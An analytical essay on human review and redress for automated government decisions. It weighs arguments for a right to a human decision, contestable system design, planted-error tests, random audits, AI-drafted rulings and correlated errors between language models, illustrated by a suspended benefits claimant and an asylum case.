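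Surveys are a weak basis for a permanent right because preferences can also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* predicts that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for AI decisions. Surveys still matter to a government today because some research links being heard by an official to later compliance with the law, although Huq notes that other researchers have challenged that evidence.

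### Someone who can answer for the decision

Anyone who exercises power over another person should be able to give reasons, take the blame and face consequences. A program cannot lose its job or feel shame. If both statements are true, a person has to be accountable for each decision.

But that person need not be the one who decides the case. The manager who set the threshold at 80 can answer for the fraud program, and is arguably more responsible for Pellow's suspension than the official who clicked "confirm". Adding an official may even blur responsibility, because he can blame the program and the manager can blame him.

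A human name on a decision also does not guarantee that the person can be fully held to account for it. In the United States, a federal court upheld a judge's immunity from being sued over a ruling allegedly left entirely to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. Some accountability remains, since a higher court can normally still overturn a ruling, but the case shows how hard it can be to hold someone to account for not doing the reasoning themselves.

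In the teacher's case, it is enough for a named manager to answer for the software. If it wrongly charges her €3,900, he can admit the error and correct it without having read her file beforehand. In the asylum case, a manager can answer for the software's error rate, but not for the judgment that the applicant is lying if no person made that judgment. Someone who may send him back to the police who beat him should have to read his account and explain in writing why she does not believe it. This seems to be the strongest argument for a human reviewer, and it applies only where the decision rests on a judgment about a person that nobody can verify.

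### The legitimacy of public power

A state may use force against its citizens, so citizens need some control over whoever decides when to use it. They elect legislators, who can change the law, and governments, which appoint judges and officials. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would tolerate judgment by a machine they cannot influence through appointments.

Citizens could control a program too, by electing the people who set its rules. Huq argues that the reasons for a machine's decision already exist in its designers' choices of goal and data, and that reasons fixed in code may be harder to manipulate afterwards than those a court gives. The state also often acts without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

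Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the limits of this reply, because the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Elected politicians can control a program only if they know what it does. People who carry out a policy case by case might at least notice that it is unlawful, though many will apply it anyway.

Requiring humans to make decisions also limits how quickly power can be used. If each deportation takes an official two days, a government with 100 officials can order about 50 each working day, while a program could order 50,000. Huq accepts that this friction may be desirable in some areas, and that human decisions may help the law to develop, but regards both as reasons to design institutions in a certain way, not as grounds for an individual right to a human decision. That seems correct, since a legislature could satisfy this argument by keeping humans in the highest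 courts and in the offices that write the rules. The argument also hardly applies to a bank.

The teacher loses nothing when a program calculates her tax, because parliament set the rate and the program may apply it more faithfully than an official would. Asylum law leaves much more to the judgment of whoever decides. They must judge whether a person's fear is "well-founded", and a society may reasonably want its own members to decide how much danger is enough to meet that standard.

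### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq rejects these grounds for a general right to a human decision and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a program is well calibrated if the predicted outcome occurs for about 200 of every 1,000 people to whom it assigns a 20 per cent risk. Huq uses the term more broadly, to require that the system not rely on flawed training data, that it meet the common standards of its industry, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq leaves the details to later work.

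One successful claim under this right could remove a faulty rule for everyone it affects, such as a rule that adds points for living in a certain district. Pellow could argue that a register with a long backlog is flawed data, and a court could order the city to clear the backlog.

But suppose the register is right for 99 claimants in 100 and wrong for Pellow, and the program meets every standard. On Huq's view, whether Pellow is wronged depends on whether the system that classified her was flawed, not on the error alone. Huq compares this to criminal trials, where the standard of proof allows some wrongful convictions.

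The comparison supports Huq's argument less than it seems to. Courts tolerate some wrongful convictions because they cannot tell which ones are wrongful. When new evidence identifies one, most legal systems provide some way to reopen the case. Pellow has the lease as evidence, so the city would be refusing to correct a known error.

Huq also limits the proposal to decisions that suit machines, which excludes those with too little data, no measurable outcome to predict, or an ethical element. The asylum claim is excluded on at least two of these grounds, so Huq's argument does not support automating it. But the ethical limit was based on what machine learning could do in 2020, and Huq saw no prospect of that changing in the foreseeable future. Language models now write coherent legal opinions. If they come to handle moral questions well, the ethical limit will no longer apply, and anyone who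 still wants a human involved in asylum claims will have to rely on answerability or legitimacy.

### Does a right to contest need a human?

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside controls on whole systems. They would consider extending it to decisions by private companies. This answers Huq fairly well, because Pellow needs both kinds of protection. Calibration protects people who never notice a mistake, but a person whom a good system gets wrong still needs a way to contest the decision.

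Kaminski and Urban examine existing schemes that handle large numbers of disputes, including American rules on disputed credit card charges and on copyright complaints about online content. These schemes suggest that people contesting a decision need a way to submit reasons and evidence, and someone or something that must consider them and can change the result. A human can do this, but in some cases a program could too. For example, it could cancel a €90 charge within seconds if the customer denies having made the purchase and the shop cannot produce a receipt.

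The teacher could therefore have a full right to contest her bill without a human reviewer, provided that the second program does not repeat the first one's mistake. Brazil's law does not include that safeguard, because it lets a company use the same program for both steps. Using two copies of one model would be little better, since they would probably make the same errors. She would need a court to argue that the tax rule itself was unlawful, because a program that applies the rule cannot decide whether it is lawful.

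An asylum seeker's right to contest should include a person who hears him and signs the decision. The strongest objection is that people might die as a result. If officials wrongly refused 10 of every 100 genuine refugees and a program would refuse only 5, insisting on the official would send five more people back into danger, and most refugees would surely choose the program. Nobody can produce such figures yet, because nobody knows which refused applicants were telling the truth. If someone finds a way to measure these errors and the program makes fewer, the case for letting an official overrule the program when it would accept an applicant will be very weak. There would still be a case for requiring an official's agreement before a refusal, because this could only add protection, though it would also mean accepting some people who do not qualify.

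## What would make review and redress work better?

Laws that require human review rarely require evidence that it improves decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised officials' discretion, and seven called for meaningful human input. None required an authority to test, before launch, how well its staff would work with the algorithm.

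### Proof before deployment

Green objects that most research finds people unable to do what policies requiring human oversight expect of them. These policies also make it easier to introduce a bad system and blame its operators. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition program misidentified him. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

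Green would require an authority to publish a written justification before it uses an algorithm. The authority would first have to consider whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. A reliable program would be allowed to calculate a teacher's tax, because the task needs little discretion. People should make decisions that need a lot of discretion, such as those on asylum claims, and even a reliable program should assist them only if tests show that it helps. Green would prohibit some uses however accurate the program is.

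The authority would then have to run experiments, first with lay people and then with officials, to show that its staff can oversee the program. It would also need a plan for monitoring the staff after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green models this approval step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

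A trial in Joan Pellow's city could take fairly little staff time. Twenty officials could each decide 100 old claims for which investigators have since established the correct answer, seeing the fraud score for only half of the claims. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take about 670 hours in total, less than half of one person's working year.

The results might overstate how well the officials review decisions, because they would probably read more carefully during a test than in their daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight is either theoretical or relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Monitoring after launch therefore matters as much as the trial, and *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* likewise calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works.

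Testing also helps catch changes that seem to improve review but don't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new screen for checking the work of AI agents. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Green wants regulators to presume that oversight fails until an authority proves otherwise. This may be too strict, since the child welfare workers in Pennsylvania did notice many faulty scores. But their success depended on things that vary between offices, such as access to the original records, so it is reasonable to require evidence from each office. Evidence that oversight works would not justify every system, because, as Green points out, even perfect reviewers cannot make an unjust program acceptable.

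### Systems built to be contested

According to *Conceptualising Contestability*, most people who commented on Australia's AI ethics framework thought of contesting a decision as appealing it afterwards. Marco Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) instead proposes designing systems so that people can contest their decisions. At a minimum, users and third parties should be able to "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision", Almada writes in a passage quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021). Almada also wants people a system is likely to affect to help design it, according to Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine. In a design workshop, for example, a claimant could have told the city that people don't understand the phrase "irregularities in household composition".

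In a city that followed this advice, Pellow would open a page showing "Adults at this address: 2. Source: population register, last updated in February". A button next to this entry would let her report a mistake and upload her son's lease. Her objection would pause the suspension and go to an official, and any correction would also go to the registry. The system would also store the facts and rules behind each decision, which Colorado's benefits system did not do. *Contestable AI by Design*, a poster by the designer Kars Alfrink, adds tools that let third parties examine the system and ask for intervention on behalf of individuals or groups.

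This design helps people notice and contest mistakes, the two stages at which most wrong decisions escape correction. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 social media users chose not to appeal. Some did not know how, and others expected no reply. In the earlier example of a city with 5,000 wrong decisions, complaints corrected 288. If better design raised the share of people who notice a mistake from 60 to 90 per cent, and the share of those who do and then contest it from 12 to 30 per cent, complaints would correct 1,080.

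Those gains are hypothetical. When *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) appeared, nobody had validated Alfrink's framework, and it lacked examples that practitioners could easily apply. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) cites user studies in which contestability affected how fair people thought a system was, but a system can seem fairer without correcting more mistakes. The city would also have to answer more complaints, including some from cheats who only want to delay a suspension.

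### Deciding before seeing the score

Green considers this precaution against over-reliance one of the more promising ways to improve oversight. An official who writes down his first view also creates a record that a manager can check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about reviewing AI-written software, recommends tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the reviewer and the machine disagree.

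Suppose an official disagrees with the program in 60 of 500 claims and then switches to its answer in 59 of them. Either the program was right in nearly all of those 60 claims, which the city can check, or he defers to it too easily. If he never disagrees, he may be guessing the program's answer.

This takes more time, because the official has to read the whole file even when the program is right. An office that cannot do this for every claim could require it for a random tenth of them, without telling the official in advance which ones.

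### Planted errors and random audits

Airport security software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a bag and records whether the screener notices. A benefits office could test its officials in the same way with invented claims. One claim might contain a flag based on the register and, further down, a lease that disproves it. The office would also have to include claims with correct flags, since an official who rejected every flag would otherwise get a perfect score.

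*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking over time the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, and comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is known to be wrong. The comparison can identify reviewers who never override a machine that makes mistakes, and so are not really reviewing it.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well a single official catches errors. If he catches 12 of 20 planted errors, his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. If the whole office catches 120 of 200, the range is 53 to 67 per cent, which is narrow enough to show whether its reviewers are improving.

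Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions may be hard for people to catch too. The mistake in Pellow's case began with one, a form that a registry clerk never processed.

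Random audits look for real errors rather than planted ones. A team draws a random sample of uncontested decisions and decides each case again without seeing the earlier result. The team has to phone the claimants or ask them for evidence, because otherwise it will rely on the same inaccurate register and repeat the original mistake.

An audit's precision depends almost entirely on the size of its sample. If a team audits 2,000 decisions and finds 100 wrong, the true share of wrong decisions is probably between 4 and 6 per cent, whether the sample came from 80,000 decisions or 3 million. Auditors could therefore greatly reduce the uncertainty about how many of the 3.6 million unappealed Medicare Advantage refusals were wrong. But an audit directly helps only the people in the sample, so the authority still has to find the others who were wrongly refused.

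### Reviews that nobody has to request

One way to protect people who never complain is to have a person review every decision with grave consequences before it takes effect. The city could do this whenever a suspension would leave a family unable to pay its rent. Canada requires a human decision when a system as a whole has a high impact, but a rule applied to each case would also cover a grave decision by a generally harmless system.

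Such a rule needs a narrow definition of "grave", because an official who receives forty grave cases in a morning will soon go back to confirming decisions without properly reviewing them. He may also change correct decisions to wrong ones. The city can limit the harm by allowing this review only to lift or soften a sanction, so that his mistakes cost money but do not leave an honest claimant worse off.

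Another way to improve redress is to search for similar cases whenever someone wins an appeal. After Pellow's appeal, the city could list every suspension that relied on a register entry from before the backlog. If there were 130, checking them at 45 minutes each would take about 98 hours. Michigan's experience suggests that a search can correct many more cases than appeals alone. Appeals had resolved fewer than 5,000 fraud cases, but the state reversed about 44,000 fraud findings when it reviewed them systematically.

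The duty to search would also make losing a case more expensive, so an authority might fight harder or quietly pay a claimant before a tribunal can rule. Australia's government protected Robodebt by accepting defeats in individual cases, so the duty should apply whenever the authority changes a decision, including after an informal complaint. A search would be wasteful after a typing error in one file. The reviewer could therefore record the cause of each mistake, and the authority would search only if the cause was a faulty rule or a shared source of data.

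### Ten reviewers or less than one

Suppose a national benefits agency makes one million decisions a year and reviews 2 per cent of them, or 20,000. At 45 minutes each, the reviews take 15,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,500 hours a year, so the agency needs ten reviewers. At three minutes each, the same reviews take 1,000 hours, which one person could complete in two-thirds of a year.

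Six of the ten reviewers could handle 12,000 complaints, three could examine the 6,000 most serious decisions, and one could audit 2,000 decisions that nobody contested. Planting 500 invented claims would require another quarter-time reviewer. If each reviewer costs €70,000 a year, the ten would cost €700,000, or 70 cents per decision.

An agency that reports 20,000 "full reviews" a year but employs one reviewer can't be reviewing cases fully, because the reviewer has only four and a half minutes for each. Outsiders can calculate this from the staffing figures even if the agency doesn't publish the time per case.

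They also need to know how long a proper review takes. Figures in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) imply that British officials needed about 72 minutes to go through an asylum interview transcript without AI. If a ministry reported ten-minute reviews of such cases, its reviewers could hardly have read the transcripts.

The median review time is more revealing than the average. If a reviewer spends one minute on 90 cases and 80 minutes on each of the other ten, the average is almost nine minutes but the median is one. A very short median suggests inadequate review, unless the cases were simple. A long median does not prove that the reviews were good, since an official can leave a file open without working on it.

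### AI that helps reviewers

The Home Office tested two AI tools between May and December 2024 for first decisions on asylum claims, not appeals. One summarises interview transcripts, and officials who used it finished reviewing them 23 minutes sooner. The other finds information about the applicant's country and saved 37 minutes per case. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found no effect on their quality.

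In the pilot, specialists read every summary before the officials did and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore does not show what officials do with a bad summary, and the 23 minutes saved do not account for the specialists' time. If a specialist takes 23 minutes to check a summary, the office saves no time. The officials interviewed said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influences them.

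In a 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said that the summarisation tool was not yet in operational use. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, applicants do not see the tools' output or learn that officials will use AI. If a summary left out why a man told nobody about a beating for two years, he would have no chance to point out the omission.

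Nevada has applied AI to unemployment benefit appeals. A state employee called a referee still holds the hearing. Google's system then uses the transcript, the documents and the law to draft a ruling, which the referee must approve. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claims that decisions are up to 75 per cent faster.

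In March 2026, shortly before Nevada's planned launch of AI for unemployment appeals, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the AI takes five minutes to draft a ruling and a referee takes another 10 to 30 to check it. Referees need about three hours on average to write a ruling themselves, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI*, so the AI would cut a typical case to 15 to 35 minutes. But simple rulings take only ten minutes to write without the AI, so using it would make them slower.

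Nevada's contract requires the system to produce rulings that staff judge correct nine times in ten. That could leave the referee with 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000. She is better placed to notice them than the official in Pellow's case, because she has heard the witnesses. She is less certain to notice a wrong legal rule. During testing, the system sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents, though the agency says it has fixed both problems.

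*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. The best of 15 models answered about 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly. But when the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were right. The models had to answer from memory, so a system with access to the statutes should do better.

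### When both systems make the same mistake

An AI system could also decide first appeals by itself. Suppose another system has made 1,000 decisions and got 100 wrong. If the appeal system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the first, it will miss about 10 of those 100 mistakes. If it repeats half of the first system's mistakes, it will miss 50, and the people affected will have had little chance of winning their appeals.

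Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge.

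In Litvak's more encouraging experiment, the AI reviewers together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best one alone. An error counted as caught if any one of the systems noticed it, so this result is consistent with the other findings. Litvak did not count false alarms, which might also have added up across the systems. A second system can therefore help find possible mistakes, but an authority should measure how far its errors overlap with the first system's before letting it reject appeals.

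Two independent models could still copy the same mistake from past cases. If an appeal system looks up similar cases, it may follow their outcomes even when those outcomes were wrong. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a test for this. The tester picks requests that the model approves between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, shows it similar past cases, and then reverses the recorded outcomes of those cases. If the model's answers change, it is relying on past outcomes and not only on the facts.

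The safest arrangement for now is probably to let the AI grant appeals but not reject them. It could restore Pellow's payment within minutes of reading the lease, and a person would decide any appeal it would otherwise reject. Shared errors would then delay her appeal but not end it. The authority would have more time for difficult cases, though it would sometimes pay someone who was not entitled to the money.

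### What HUDERIA asks

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four parts: an analysis of the system's context and risks, consultation with the people affected, a detailed assessment of the impacts, and a plan to deal with them. Users repeat the assessment whenever the system or its surroundings change. The method is voluntary, and the Council of Europe stresses that it is not an aid to interpreting its AI treaty.

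A city that used it would consider, before building the fraud program, whether it needs AI at all and whether it has enough staff to control the risks. The staffing calculation would fit here. The city would also rate the possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect, how far it could be reversed and how likely it is.

The Council of Europe asks whether developers have built in ways for people to review or override a decision, both before and after it takes effect, and whether operators have enough training to intervene when something goes wrong. It also warns of an "illusory" sense of oversight when the system performs most of the task.

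Users should try first to avoid harm, then to reduce it, and only then to restore the person's position or pay compensation. The Council of Europe suggests that they apply existing complaint procedures to AI, document the system, and give people clear information they can use in proceedings. They should also consider whether people need further safeguards. Where appropriate, the result should include an accessible outline of the available remedies.

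An authority can answer these sensible questions just by describing its procedures. Pellow's city could truthfully write that an official can override any score. Green would also ask how often officials override scores that are wrong. A government that adopts HUDERIA could require that figure itself, since the Council of Europe lets users adapt the method.

### Figures that states could publish

States that join the AI treaty will have to report to one another on how they apply it. They could include figures like these for each major system:

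| Figure | What it helps to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Notices sent, and the share that state the recorded facts | Whether people can notice a mistake | People may not open or understand them |
| Requests for review, as a share of adverse decisions | Whether people use the procedure | Few requests may mean few mistakes or a hidden form |
| Reversals, by cause | Which kinds of mistake reviewers correct | A high rate may reflect only strong cases |
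| Median delay, and the delay in the slowest tenth of cases | Whether help arrives in time | An office can decide quickly and pay late |
| Corrections to the system, and people repaid as a result | Whether one person's success helps others | One large correction may matter more than ten small ones |
| Wrong decisions found in random audits | How many mistakes nobody contests | Auditors may repeat the original mistake |

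The audit makes the other figures more useful because they can then be used to estimate what share of wrong decisions the agency corrected. Suppose the national agency took 100,000 adverse decisions. It reversed 6,000 after 12,000 complaints and another 600 after automatic review of the 6,000 gravest. If 5 per cent of the remaining 82,000 were wrong, as the audit suggested, 4,100 mistakes went uncorrected. The agency corrected 6,600 of 10,700 wrong decisions, or about 62 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is between roughly 57 and 67 per cent, provided that the reviewers judged correctly.
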